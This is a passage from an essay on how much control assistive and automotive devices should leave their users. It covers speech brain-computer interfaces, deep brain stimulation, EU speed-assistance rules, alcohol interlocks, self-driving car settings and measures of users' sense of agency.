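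A speech BCI can speak when its user didn't intend it to. The brain area it decodes speech from is also active when a person listens, so the device could pick up what somebody else is saying. It might also say aloud something the user was only rehearsing. The user could then appear to insult a carer, confess to something or consent to an operation.

One remedy is to keep the device silent until the user gives a separate start signal. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report that an attempted hand movement can serve as this signal, since decoders can reliably distinguish it from attempted speech. This is a hard limit, but it barely restricts users, because few people want a device to voice thoughts they haven't chosen to share. It becomes a restriction if a user's illness progresses and they can no longer produce the signal. Someone should therefore test the signal regularly and set up a second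 one before the first fails.

It is harder to give users control over the device's words, because a language model usually fills in what the decoder can't read. In 2023, one implant produced 62 words a minute from a 125,000-word vocabulary, but 23.8% of them, about 15 a minute, were wrong. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported an implant that got only about 2.5% of words wrong. Both systems used language models to reach these figures.

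A language model can change a message in the same way as the wheelchair filter, which multiplied the decoder's probabilities by probabilities based on the surroundings. Suppose a man tries to say "This soup is crap." From his brain signals, the decoder gives "crap" a probability of 0.7 and "crab" 0.3. The language model, which learned from polite text about food, gives "crap" 0.01 and "crab" 0.2. The products are 0.007 for "crap" and 0.06 for "crab." Because the second is almost nine times as large, the system replaces his complaint with "This soup is crab."

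If the user kept trying to write a rude word, a strong enough brain signal would eventually outweigh the model's predictions. But if the manufacturer adds a content filter that sets the probability of every rude word to zero, no signal can select one, however strong it is. Like the wheelchair user who wanted to turn to the wall, he probably won't learn why.

A filter can block speech that matters much more than rude words. A filter against sexual language could stop a woman from reporting that a carer assaulted her. A filter against talk of suicide could stop a patient from telling a doctor that he wants to end life-sustaining treatment, which van Stuijvenberg and colleagues treat as one of the decisions where reliable communication matters most. Some speech, such as threats, can harm others, but the law generally deals with threats after someone has made them, and people who can speak aren't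 fitted with filters. The equal-risk test therefore counts heavily against a filter that the user can't switch off.

Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues also cite an argument that language models currently give users more control, because brain signals alone are too unreliable to convey a message accurately. A man who can say "crab" and then correct it is better off than one who can't say anything. But their review also describes how a user may accept a prediction that is only close and think, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" Over time, the model could influence how people see themselves. Potential users in one interview study wanted a model that let them express their own personality, though they worried that it might reveal too much.

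Users can regain some control by hearing or reading a sentence before the device speaks it. This protects the meaning but interrupts conversation, and someone who listens to every sentence first may take twice as long to speak. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest different settings for different occasions. A user might accept fast, loosely controlled speech while getting dressed but check every sentence when discussing surgery. They also mention a proposal to let users choose how much the language model influences their speech, so that someone who wants to be rude could reduce its influence.

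Listeners also shouldn't assume that every word from the device is the user's. If an answer seems out of character, they can ask the question in another way. But they should accept an answer that the user has confirmed several times, because otherwise they are using doubt about the device as an excuse to ignore the person.

### Stimulation

Some devices send signals into the brain. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes deliver electrical pulses from a battery under the skin of the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. A clinician programs the strength of the pulses. Some systems come with a remote control that lets patients adjust the strength within hard limits the clinician has set.

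In 2012, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues described a patient who wanted more stimulation than his doctor would allow, a case retold in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* The patient, a 33-year-old German man with OCD and severe anxiety, had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. After a battery change, Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety out of 10. At 1 volt, he rated his well-being 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his well-being was 10 and his anxiety was gone. At 5 volts, he found the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

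They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales. The next day he asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a little happier in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, arguing that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their moods to vary. The man gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to check-ups.

Synofzik and his colleagues wrote that patients "don't decide how to calibrate a heart pacemaker". The counterargument in Nautilus is that few people know how to regulate a heartbeat, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. Both points have some merit, but neither Synofzik nor the patient knew what a month at 4 volts would be like, because the patient had tried that setting only briefly. *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* describes improvement as a greater openness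 to activities other than compulsive routines, which a happiness score can't measure. Synofzik could have offered a week at a slightly higher setting, with a check-up at the end and a relative to watch for signs of mania. That would have tested the patient's request and might have kept him in contact with his doctor.

A case from 1986 shows why brain stimulation needs an outer limit. An American woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and a control that let her set the stimulation herself. She found that it gave her erotic pleasure and, according to Nautilus, spent whole days pressing the button at almost full power. Over two years she neglected her family and hygiene, had several episodes of irregular heartbeat, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. This is only one patient, but her control apparently had no limit low enough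 to protect her.

Specialists disagree about how widespread the danger is. The neurologist Helen Mayberg told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system will produce people who demand more and more current. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates a pathway in that system to treat depression, replied that his team had never seen even mild mania in those patients. At worst, too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. The right limit probably depends on where the electrodes are, so a single maximum for all patients would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

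A clinician can also take away an effect that a patient already has. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper about a young woman whose OCD did not improve at first, although one setting of her stimulator suddenly made her very happy. She asked him to leave it as it was, but he switched the stimulator off, explaining that his job was to relieve her complaints, not to make her happy.

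Doctors do not have to provide every benefit a patient wants, particularly when the treatment is expensive and experimental. That argument supports refusing to implant electrodes in a healthy person who would like to be more cheerful. It is weaker once the electrodes are in place and the patient has no other way to keep the effect. The patient's wish to stay happy was reasonable if she understood where the feeling came from and still preferred it to being both ill and miserable, even though one could call her happiness an illusion because her compulsions still governed her life.

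The hardest question about brain stimulation is whether the stimulation itself has produced the patient's wish to keep it. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received his electrodes, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. The range of workable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017).

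His doctors asked him to choose while he was competent. He chose to keep the stimulation and to live in a psychiatric hospital, where the law would allow others to restrain him. His choice resembles a Ulysses contract, and it deserved respect because he had experienced both states and could weigh them when he decided.

The same procedure would help in the other two cases. The German man asked for more stimulation while at 3 volts, where he was close to normal, and he already knew how 4 volts felt. That is fairly good evidence that the wish was his own. The young woman asked while the current was making her happy, which is weaker evidence. Denys could have asked her again with the stimulator off. If she still wanted the setting back, he could not have attributed her request to the current.

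### Which limits suit which device

For movement, most limits should slow the device, require the user to confirm, or make its actions easy to undo. People can usually see an arm going wrong, and a wrong movement often does no harm if it stops in time. An absolute limit makes sense where the injury would be quick and severe, as with boiling water near the woman's face, or where someone else would be hurt, as with a baby held in an arm that the user can't reliably stop. A limit that exists only because the decoder is unreliable should loosen as the decoder improves.

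For speech, the firm limit should be that the device outputs no words without the user's signal. The user should be able to switch off any content filter. Speech errors are easier to put right than physical injuries such as scalds, because the user can correct a wrong word and the listener can ask again. A paralysed person also relies on speech to contest every other limit, as well as limits on speech itself.

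Clinicians should set firm limits on stimulation, because too much current can impair the judgement a patient would use to notice the problem. The device may need a lower limit as well as an upper one, since reducing the current left the man with Parkinson's disease unable to get out of bed. Patients should be able to adjust the setting themselves within these limits. The patient and clinician should agree on the range while the patient is able to weigh the decision, and a patient who disagrees should be able to get a second opinion from someone who can reprogram the device.

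If one implant eventually does more than one of these jobs, each limit should apply to a particular output, not to the whole implant. If the woman spills her coffee and her installer tightens the limit on her arm, her voice should work as it did before.

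## Setting limits on driven and self-driving cars

Pressing the accelerator leaves little doubt about what a driver wants, so speed assistance has less to infer than a brain decoder, but it still has to determine the speed limit. A camera can read the signs, and a satellite receiver can locate the car on a digital map of speed limits. Many cars use both, because each can miss a limit that the other provides.

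The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) has required speed assistance in every new car sold in the EU since July 2024. Drivers must be able to switch the system off, although it comes back on each time they start the car. Even when it is on, they must be able to go faster than the speed it prompts. The strict 50 km/h cap in the running example therefore wouldn't meet the requirement.

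The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules and lets manufacturers choose between warning the driver and controlling the speed. If a car warns with a flashing light and a sound, the sound starts after the car has been just above the limit for six seconds, or 30% above it for three. The sound may last no more than five seconds, to avoid annoying the driver, and it needn't return until something changes, such as the car reaching a road with a lower limit. A driver could therefore hear the sound for five seconds and then keep driving at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for most of a trip across town.

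A car that controls speed must start to intervene within 1.5 seconds of passing the speed limit. It cuts engine power and may also brake gently. The driver can override it by pressing the accelerator harder or deeper. The manufacturer must not require him to press it all the way to the floor, but he can choose that stricter setting, which is a mild form of the self-binding that Ulysses wanted. After an override, control stays suspended until the car slows to the limit, the limit falls, or the driver takes his foot off the accelerator for more than six seconds.

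To win approval, a system must have the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance in a test drive, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. The requirement excludes damaged or covered signs, fog, heavy rain and snow. The owner's manual must explain that the driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit. Errors do little harm when the driver can override them by pressing the pedal harder, but an absolute cap with the same error rate would sometimes hold a car at 30 km/h on a fast road.

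The EU treats other driving aids similarly. Drivers must be able to override automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping. The only system the regulation expressly forbids switching off is the event data recorder, which stores the car's speed and braking around the time of a collision. The recorder doesn't stop drivers from doing anything, though it can affect what happens to them afterwards.

### How many crashes a firmer limit would prevent

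The case for a speed cap that drivers can't override depends on estimates that it would prevent many more crashes than a warning. These estimates are calculated, because no country has imposed such a cap on all its drivers and then counted the crashes. *Intelligent Speed Adaptation (ISA)*, by Doecke, Raftery and colleagues, notes that previous studies worked out the reduction from changes in speed and speed's effect on injury risk.

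In *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, written after a 1997–2000 project, Carsten and Tate estimated that speed warnings in every vehicle in Britain would prevent 10% of injury accidents and 18% of fatal ones, while a mandatory speed cap would prevent 20% and 37%. For warnings, they assumed that each 1 km/h cut in average speed reduces accidents by 3%. For the cap, they added the benefit of eliminating the highest speeds in traffic.

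They calculated the 37% cut in deaths from the 20% cut in injury accidents instead of estimating it separately, so an error in the 20% would carry over to the 37%. They used a rule from earlier research, by which injury accidents change with the square of average speed and fatal accidents with the fourth power. If a cap reduces injury accidents to 0.8 of their former number, fatal accidents fall to 0.8², or 0.64, of theirs. That is a cut of 36%, which matches their 37% apart from rounding.

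A later project had better data on behaviour. For *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation*, Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008) lent 79 people cars fitted with a speed limiter for six months. The limiter was off for the first month, on for the next four, and off again for the last. It kept the car to the speed limit by cutting the throttle and, if necessary, braking, but drivers could override it with a button on the steering wheel or by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

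With the limiter on, people drove significantly less of their distance above the speed limit on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads. Once it was off again, overall speeding returned to about its original level. Young drivers, men and people who had said they intended to speed overrode the limiter more often, which made it least effective for the drivers who most needed it. In one of the four groups, observers also saw people drive through more amber lights while the limiter was on, perhaps to make up lost time.

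The trial measured speeds and overrides, not a reduction in crashes. To estimate the effect of an absolute cap, Carsten and colleagues used only the driving during which nobody had overridden the limiter. This is a reasonable way to estimate speeds under a cap, but it can't be used to predict how people would behave if they couldn't override it. They might tamper with the cap or take more risks at junctions. The trial didn't test warnings, so the researchers took their relative effect from a French experiment.

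The estimated effect also depends heavily on the choice of formula. On 30 mph roads, an absolute cap reduced injury crashes by 34%, 40% or 64%, depending on which of three sets of formulas Carsten and colleagues used. They preferred the set that gave 40%. Under all three sets, warnings prevented about 1% or less of injury crashes on those roads.

Day, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, cite a further British estimate from 2012. It concerns serious injuries rather than fatal and serious accidents, so the comparison with Carsten and Tate is only approximate:

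| Type of speed assistance | Fatal and serious accidents prevented (Carsten and Tate) | Serious injuries prevented (2012 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 14% | 3% |
| Limiter used at the driver's discretion | 15% | 12% |
| Limiter that drivers can't override | 29% | Up to 29% |

In both sets of estimates, an absolute cap prevents about twice as much harm as an optional limiter, or more. Warnings look much less effective in the later set. The EU allows manufacturers to fit warnings without a limiter, so its law may save far fewer lives than the figures people quote for limiters suggest.

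We can't yet tell from road deaths whether speed assistance saves lives. *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) links a 15% fall in EU road deaths to the introduction of speed assistance from 2020. But the EU didn't require it in new models until July 2022, and the pandemic kept many people off the roads in 2020.

### What drivers say about losing control

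Day and colleagues interviewed 40 British drivers, half of whom had a limiter in their own car. Most found the technology acceptable as long as they could turn it off and override it. Of the 20 who had one, six kept it on all the time, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it.

American drivers seem to have similar attitudes. For *ISA in the USA?*, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 1,802 of them for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Each person rated one of three systems: a warning, a pedal that pushes back or a speed limiter. More than 60% of those who rated the warning found it acceptable, compared with about half for each of the other two. The preference for warnings shrank after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. People were still 21% more likely to say they would leave the pedal system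 on than the limiter.

The speed at which the system intervened mattered at least as much as the kind of system. A quarter to a third of each group accepted an intervention at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, but majorities accepted one at 10 mph over. The survey's options were based on the systems in European cars, which drivers can override, so the results don't show how many Americans would accept an absolute cap.

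The Californian survey included a more direct question about freedom. Of its 286 respondents, 181 thought speed assistance intruded on their driving freedom, 59 did not, and 41 were unsure. However, 155 supported making it compulsory in all new vehicles, so at least 50 must have thought it intrusive and still supported requiring it. These views are compatible, since someone can feel restricted by a rule and still think it justified.

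When Ghanipoor Machiani and colleagues asked which type of system people preferred, 104 chose one that adjusts the car's behaviour but allows an override, and six chose one that controls the speed without the driver's input. In written comments, one person asked for a way to override the system in emergencies, and another objected to insurers buying data on driving habits and raising premiums. EU rules partly address the concern about data by forbidding speed assistance systems to keep records of particular speeding incidents, except those the system needs or other vehicle rules require.

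The survey recruited people mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Its sample was small and may not represent California. Some of its figures also conflict. One chart shows that 45.2% of respondents with experience of speed assistance favoured systems that intervene, which would be about 66 people, not six. The 155 supporters of compulsion are about 55% of those who answered, but another chart shows support of 78.3% among people with experience of speed assistance and 84.0% among those without. Both sets of figures show that more than half supported compulsion.

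The same researchers searched more than two million complaints to the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and found 100,477 that they considered relevant. That total is weak evidence about speed assistance, because the complaints went back to 1949 and the search terms included "throttle" and "cruise control". Many concerned cars that sped up without the driver wanting them to, and the word "override" appeared only 173 times. The complaints are better evidence of a different danger, that any system that can control the throttle can fail and make a car go too fast as well as too slowly.

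### Two limits on starting a car

An earlier limit in the United States increased seat belt use but failed politically. Most new cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. The sensors could register a bag of shopping or a dog as a passenger. The researcher Leon Robertson observed belt use of 59% in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light.

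Drivers hated the seat belt interlock. In October 1974, Congress banned the government from requiring it and limited compulsory warning buzzers to eight seconds. US law still prevents the road safety agency from requiring one.

Americans' rejection of the interlock doesn't necessarily mean they would reject every device that makes them drive safely, including a speed cap. The interlock mainly protected the person it restricted, so many people saw it as paternalism, whereas a speed cap protects pedestrians. The interlock also acted every time someone started the car, even when a careful driver only wanted to move it up the driveway. A driver who keeps to the speed limit hardly notices a cap, as long as the cap has the right limit.

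The second limit on starting is still unfinished. In its 2021 infrastructure law, Congress told NHTSA to require technology in new cars that can detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. The technology has to be passive, which means the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. It could measure alcohol in the air or through the skin of a finger on the start button, or monitor how the person drives.

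The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that the government could use it to stop cars remotely, although the law doesn't require remote control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to cut off funding for the requirement.

A drunk driver endangers other people, so the harm principle supports this limit much more strongly than it supports the belt interlock. But even a fairly accurate sensor would stop many sober drivers. Suppose Americans start 500 million car journeys a day, one driver in 500 is over the alcohol limit, and a sensor catches 95% of those drivers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Each day it would stop 950,000 drunk drivers and about 499,000 sober ones, so roughly a third of the people it stopped would be sober. Some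 of them would be alone in a car park at night.

It would help to let anyone the sensor flagged take a breath test and drive away if it found no alcohol. If that test wrongly failed one sober driver in a hundred, and its errors were independent of the sensor's, about 5,000 sober drivers a day would still be blocked. This would be an unusual kind of overridable block, because the driver would lift it by passing a test instead of by insisting. A breath test for alcohol couldn't clear a driver whom a sensor had flagged for tiredness or drugs.

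EU law is milder. New cars must have a standard interface that makes it easy to fit an alcohol interlock later, but they don't need the interlock itself. A country can then require interlocks only for drivers with a record of drink-driving.

### Limiters for convicted speeders

Some American lawmakers have taken the same approach to speed. In 2024, Washington, D.C. adopted a law to put speed limiters in the cars of people convicted of serious speeding offences. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets judges order a limiter for some dangerous speeders. Washington State's law starts in 2029 and applies to people who want to drive again after losing their licence for reckless or excessive speeding. It allows them to exceed the limit three times a month.

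The evidence from Britain supports requiring limiters for offenders, because drivers who meant to speed overrode the optional limiter most. Laws that do this are also easier to justify than a cap for everyone, because the offender has already put others at risk and a court can examine the case. A limiter restricts the offender less than a suspended licence would, although a judge should also compare it with milder penalties.

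The monthly allowance is a mandatory cap with a fixed number of exceptions, a compromise Carsten and Tate had already considered. It lets a driver respond to an emergency without letting him speed to work every day. But each release counts the same whatever the reason, so he could use all three in the first week and have none left when he needed one. A better rule might allow any number of releases but record each one for a court to review. That would require keeping data on his driving, which is easier to defend for someone with a conviction than for the general public.

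A limiter also restricts everyone else who drives the car. If a convicted man shares it with his wife, the limit applies to her too, although she has done nothing wrong. A limiter that worked only when he was driving would be fairer, but it would need to identify the driver, and he could ask her to start the car for him.

### What the occupant of a self-driving car may decide

Someone in a self-driving car can't make it go faster by pressing a pedal. The Commission's rules allow speed assistance to switch itself off while an automated system controls the speed, since there may be nobody to warn. The occupant can influence the car only through the instructions it accepts. In Waymo's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers in several American cities, a passenger chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but can't choose how fast it drives.

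Passengers should have a lot of say over the route. Someone may want to avoid a tunnel that frightens them, or a street where a violent former partner lives, and they shouldn't have to explain why. A longer route has little effect on other people. The car may refuse a closed road or one it can't handle, but it should tell the passenger which reason applies.

A passenger should also always be able to ask the car to stop. The car should show that it has accepted the request, immediately start looking for a safe place to stop, and let him out there. It shouldn't halt wherever it is, because a frightened passenger might ask to stop in the middle lane of a motorway, where stopping could kill him and the people behind. The limit applies to where the car stops, but the car shouldn't be able to refuse to stop at all, because that would trap the passenger until the end of the journey.

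Speed and driving style need more care because they affect people outside the car. A passenger with a bad back might ask for gentle braking and slow corners, which is reasonable on most roads, although driving very slowly on a fast road could be dangerous. Someone who is late might want shorter gaps to the car in front. Manufacturers shouldn't offer that option, because it would save him a few seconds by putting other people at risk.

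Tesla has offered something close to it. Its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible, so the car isn't fully self-driving. In 2022, the company recalled about 54,000 vehicles because the software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no one nearby. In October 2025, it released a profile called "Mad Max", with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than the existing "Hurry" profile. Drivers soon reported that their cars were going well above the speed limit. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla and that the driver was responsible for obeying traffic laws.

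That answer is right about the law, but the setting also changes the driver's decision. A driver who pushes through a resisting pedal is choosing to speed on that road at that moment, and has to keep choosing it. Someone who picks "Mad Max" on Monday may be speeding past a school on Thursday without having thought about it again, because the profile turns an override into the car's normal behaviour. It would be better for such a system to keep to the limit by default and require a separate action each time the driver wants to exceed it.

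### When safety requires breaking a rule

Nick Reed and colleagues argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2021) that a self-driving car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes be less safe. Their examples are speeding and driving onto the pavement. A human driver may briefly speed up to avoid a collision, or put two wheels on an empty pavement to let an ambulance through. Traffic law works partly because drivers, police and courts use judgement in such cases. A self-driving car needs that judgement built into its program.

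Reed and colleagues doubt that lawmakers could solve this by writing new traffic rules for automated cars. They propose that governments, with help from the public, define an "ethical goal function", a formula that weights each kind of harm and each broken rule. Manufacturers would design cars to score well on it. Regions could choose their own weights and change them as they learned.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how it might work. The car gives each possible action a cost:

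cost = chance of a crash × harm of the crash + penalty for breaking a rule

Suppose a lorry starts to move into the car's lane. If the car stays at 50 km/h, the chance of a crash is 2% and the harm from a crash is 100, so the expected harm is 2. If the car speeds up to 60 km/h for a few seconds, the chance falls to 0.5% and the expected harm to 0.5, but a penalty for speeding is added. With a penalty of 1, the total is 1.5, so the car speeds up. With a penalty of 2, the total is 2.5, so it stays at 50. A hard limit is an infinite penalty, so the car would stay at 50 even if a crash were certain.

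The car's estimates of the chances may be wrong, and small errors could change which choice is better. If the true chance of a crash after speeding up were 1.5% instead of 0.5%, staying at 50 would have been better. Other people also rely on cars to follow the rules. A pedestrian who sees a car mount the pavement can't know that its software has classified the pavement as empty. These are reasons for a high penalty, though not an infinite one, and for recording each exception so that investigators can check it.

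The argument doesn't support "Mad Max", because it allows a car to break a rule only when doing so reduces danger, not when a passenger is in a hurry. It does weaken the case for a cap that no program can exceed. It also supports an emergency override in cars with human drivers, although drivers will use the override for other purposes too.

### Who should choose the car's ethics setting

In very rare crashes, a car may be able to protect its passenger only by putting someone else in danger. In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" for such cases. The passenger would set it anywhere between altruistic, which favours other people, and egoistic, which favours those in the car, with impartial in the middle. The passenger, instead of the manufacturer, would then make the choice and perhaps bear some of the liability for it.

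In a paper first published online in 2016, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that all self-driving cars should have the same mandatory ethics setting, which minimises total harm. They thought that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

Suppose that in each of these crashes the car must sacrifice either its one passenger or two people in another car. Over a lifetime, each person has a one in a million chance of being the single passenger and a two in a million chance of being one of the other two. The table gives one person's chance of dying, per million:

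| This person's setting | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1 | 3 |
| Egoistic | 0 | 2 |

This person lowers their own risk by one in a million by choosing the egoistic setting, whatever the others do. But if everybody chooses it, each faces a risk of two in a million instead of one. A mandatory setting would halve the risk for all of them, so each has a selfish reason to vote for it.

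The example assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in either position. This isn't true of pedestrians and cyclists, who can be victims of other people's settings but have no knob of their own. That strengthens the case against an egoistic setting, because some of the people harmed get nothing in return.

In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published in 2016, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. If a mandatory setting put people off self-driving cars that were much safer overall, it could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Regulators might therefore accept a single setting that gives passengers some preference, but this risk doesn't justify letting each passenger choose.

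It may be worth keeping the part of the knob that lets an adult alone in a car choose to take more risk to spare others, since the harm principle gives no reason to stop her. The setting should go back to normal when she has a child in the car.

Few people will ever face such a crash, but the same conflict arises every day on a smaller scale. When a car passes a cyclist, moving further out makes the cyclist safer but may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic. A manufacturer whose cars always stay a few centimetres closer to the cyclist to protect its customer is putting that customer's safety first without telling anyone. A public rule for how much room to leave would probably protect more people than a rule for rare crashes.

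### Automation and the passenger's own reasons

A passenger who can't choose the speed or the ethics setting may still use the car to determine a great deal about her life. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control over an automated system. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand it and be able to answer for what it does.

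The first condition doesn't require a steering wheel. A car that stops when its passenger feels ill, or changes its route when she decides to visit a friend, responds to her reasons even if she never touches a control. A driver whose car has a badly designed lane-keeping system might have less real control than this passenger, despite having a wheel. Other people's reasons can also be relevant. A car that keeps to 50 km/h past a playground responds to the reasons of lawmakers and parents, which may properly override the passenger's wish to arrive early.

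Automation can increase one person's self-determination and reduce another's. A self-driving car would let a blind man who has always had to ask for lifts decide at midnight to go to the sea. A woman who loves driving on mountain roads would lose something she values if she could only ride as a passenger, even if she always got where she wanted to go. Her loss is a reason to let people keep driving where they can do it safely, but it doesn't entitle her to exceed the speed limit in a village.

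### The trip to the hospital

In the earlier example of the bleeding passenger, the hospital is 10 km away on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and the driver wants to do 70. If he never had to slow down, he would arrive in about eight and a half minutes instead of 12. Traffic lights would reduce the saving.

| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| Warning | The car beeps for a few seconds and the driver does 70 |
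| European speed control | He presses the pedal deeper, and again after each time the car slows to the limit |
| New York's limiter | He presses a button every 15 seconds |
| Offender's limiter with three exceptions a month | He does 70 if he has an exception left |
| Absolute cap | The car stays at 50 |
| Self-driving car with a fixed limit | The car stays at 50, but he has both hands free |
| Self-driving car with a public goal function | The car does 70 only if the function gives enough weight to the emergency |

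The three and a half minutes could save the passenger's life, but driving faster also makes a fatal crash more likely. If the fourth-power rule applied to a single car, going 40% faster would multiply the risk of a fatal crash by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. This is only a rough estimate because the rule describes average speeds on whole roads. A frightened driver who keeps glancing at the back seat may be more dangerous than this estimate suggests.

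In the self-driving car, he can press a cloth against the wound all the way to the hospital. For heavy bleeding, that may matter more than the minutes lost to the cap. He can't do this while driving an ordinary car, so the absolute cap is harder on him there.

A self-driving car that allowed exceptions would also need a way to check a passenger's claim of an emergency. If saying "hospital" were enough, people would also say it when they were late for a flight. The car could instead connect the passenger to an emergency operator, who could ask about the injury, send an ambulance to meet the car on the way, and permit a higher speed where the road was clear. The operator could also lift an absolute speed cap in a car with a human driver. This would work in most cities, but the phone may have no signal in a remote valley, where the ambulance is furthest away. A capped car would therefore need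 a way to lift the cap without a signal, and a record of each use so that someone could ask the driver about it the next day.

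## Measuring whether users lose control

A manufacturer that only records each time a driver lifts a speed cap will miss the trips the driver no longer takes because of it. Other measures of control have gaps too, so relying on any single one can miss a loss that matters a great deal to users.

### What each measure misses

The most direct measure is how often and how far the device changes the user's commands. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, propose logging the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the device took:

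θ = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

Here a_user is the user's command and a_output is the command the arm carries out. If the woman steers left and the arm moves diagonally, forward and left, θ is 45°. A program can calculate this while she is using the arm, whereas she can only fill in a questionnaire afterwards. But the angle ignores speed. When the 60 °C rule stops the arm, a_output is zero, so both terms in the formula are zero, and most programming languages then return an angle of 0°. The log would record perfect agreement even though the rule had overridden her command. Collier and colleagues avoided this problem because their arm moved at the speed the user commanded until it was close to the object. A log for a hard limit has to include changes in speed.

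A BCI's log contains only the decoder's output, which may not match the command the user intended. Correcting a misread command can give the user more control, so a large correction doesn't prove that the user lost control.

Task success is easy to count, but researchers usually choose the task, and an arm that quickly fetches the cup they assigned may be useless for anything else. Workload can be measured with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, performance and frustration. A device that required no input from its user could score very well, so a good score doesn't show that the user is in control.

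Researchers can measure the sense of agency directly by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." They can also estimate it indirectly by having people press a button, hear a tone, and guess the delay between the two. People tend to underestimate the delay when they caused the tone themselves. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment in which a computer helped people point a mouse at a target. This effect persisted with mild help, but medium and strong help significantly weakened it. The direct and indirect methods don't clearly agree, according to *Measuring the Sense of Agency*, so a good score on one can't replace a test with the other.

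A questionnaire can also measure the wrong thing. *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used questionnaire designed to measure people's general beliefs about their control over their mind, body and surroundings. These beliefs may hardly change between two ten-minute sessions with a robot, even if one session was much more frustrating than the other.

The measure closest to user autonomy is whether people reach goals they chose themselves. It takes longer to collect, and people may adjust their goals to what the device allows, so researchers have to ask about goals before introducing a limit. Few researchers seem to look this closely at users' lives. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 publications and found extensive research on usability but comparatively little in-depth work on how users see and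 experience themselves.

### More help and a weaker sense of agency

Collier and colleagues tested 24 people at Carnegie Mellon University, most of them under 30. Each used a joystick to guide a robotic arm to a small can of tomato paste. The arm moved only while the person used the joystick, but its direction blended the person's command with a straight line to the can. The robot's share of the blend, α, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants weren't told which. They rated four statements about control on a scale from 1 to 5.

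Ratings on all four statements fell as α rose. The paper gives test statistics (H between 51.0 and 76.9, from 120 ratings) but no effect sizes. Dividing H by one less than the number of ratings, a standard conversion to effect size, gives 0.43 to 0.65, so α accounted for roughly half the variation in the ranked ratings. That is a large effect, but both the test and the conversion treat the ratings as independent even though each person gave five. Ratings did not differ significantly between α = 0 and α = 0.25, or between α = 0.75 and α = 1.

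Performance, by contrast, improved with more help, which shortened the path to the can. Longer paths were associated with higher agency ratings (correlation 0.52), but α could produce this correlation by itself, because a higher α both straightened the path and took away some of the user's steering. Comparing each person's good and bad attempts at the same α would better test whether people feel more in control when they do worse. In some attempts with a high α, people took a nearly straight path and still rated their agency above neutral, so users can perform well without losing their sense of agency.

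In the second part of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in about 54% of the 192 attempts. This may not reflect a preference for sharing control equally, because the dial started at 0.5 and participants didn't change it during two-thirds of attempts. Collier and colleagues suspect that using the dial took too much attention. So if most users leave a limit at its default, the manufacturer learns little about what they want.

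### The kitchen experiment

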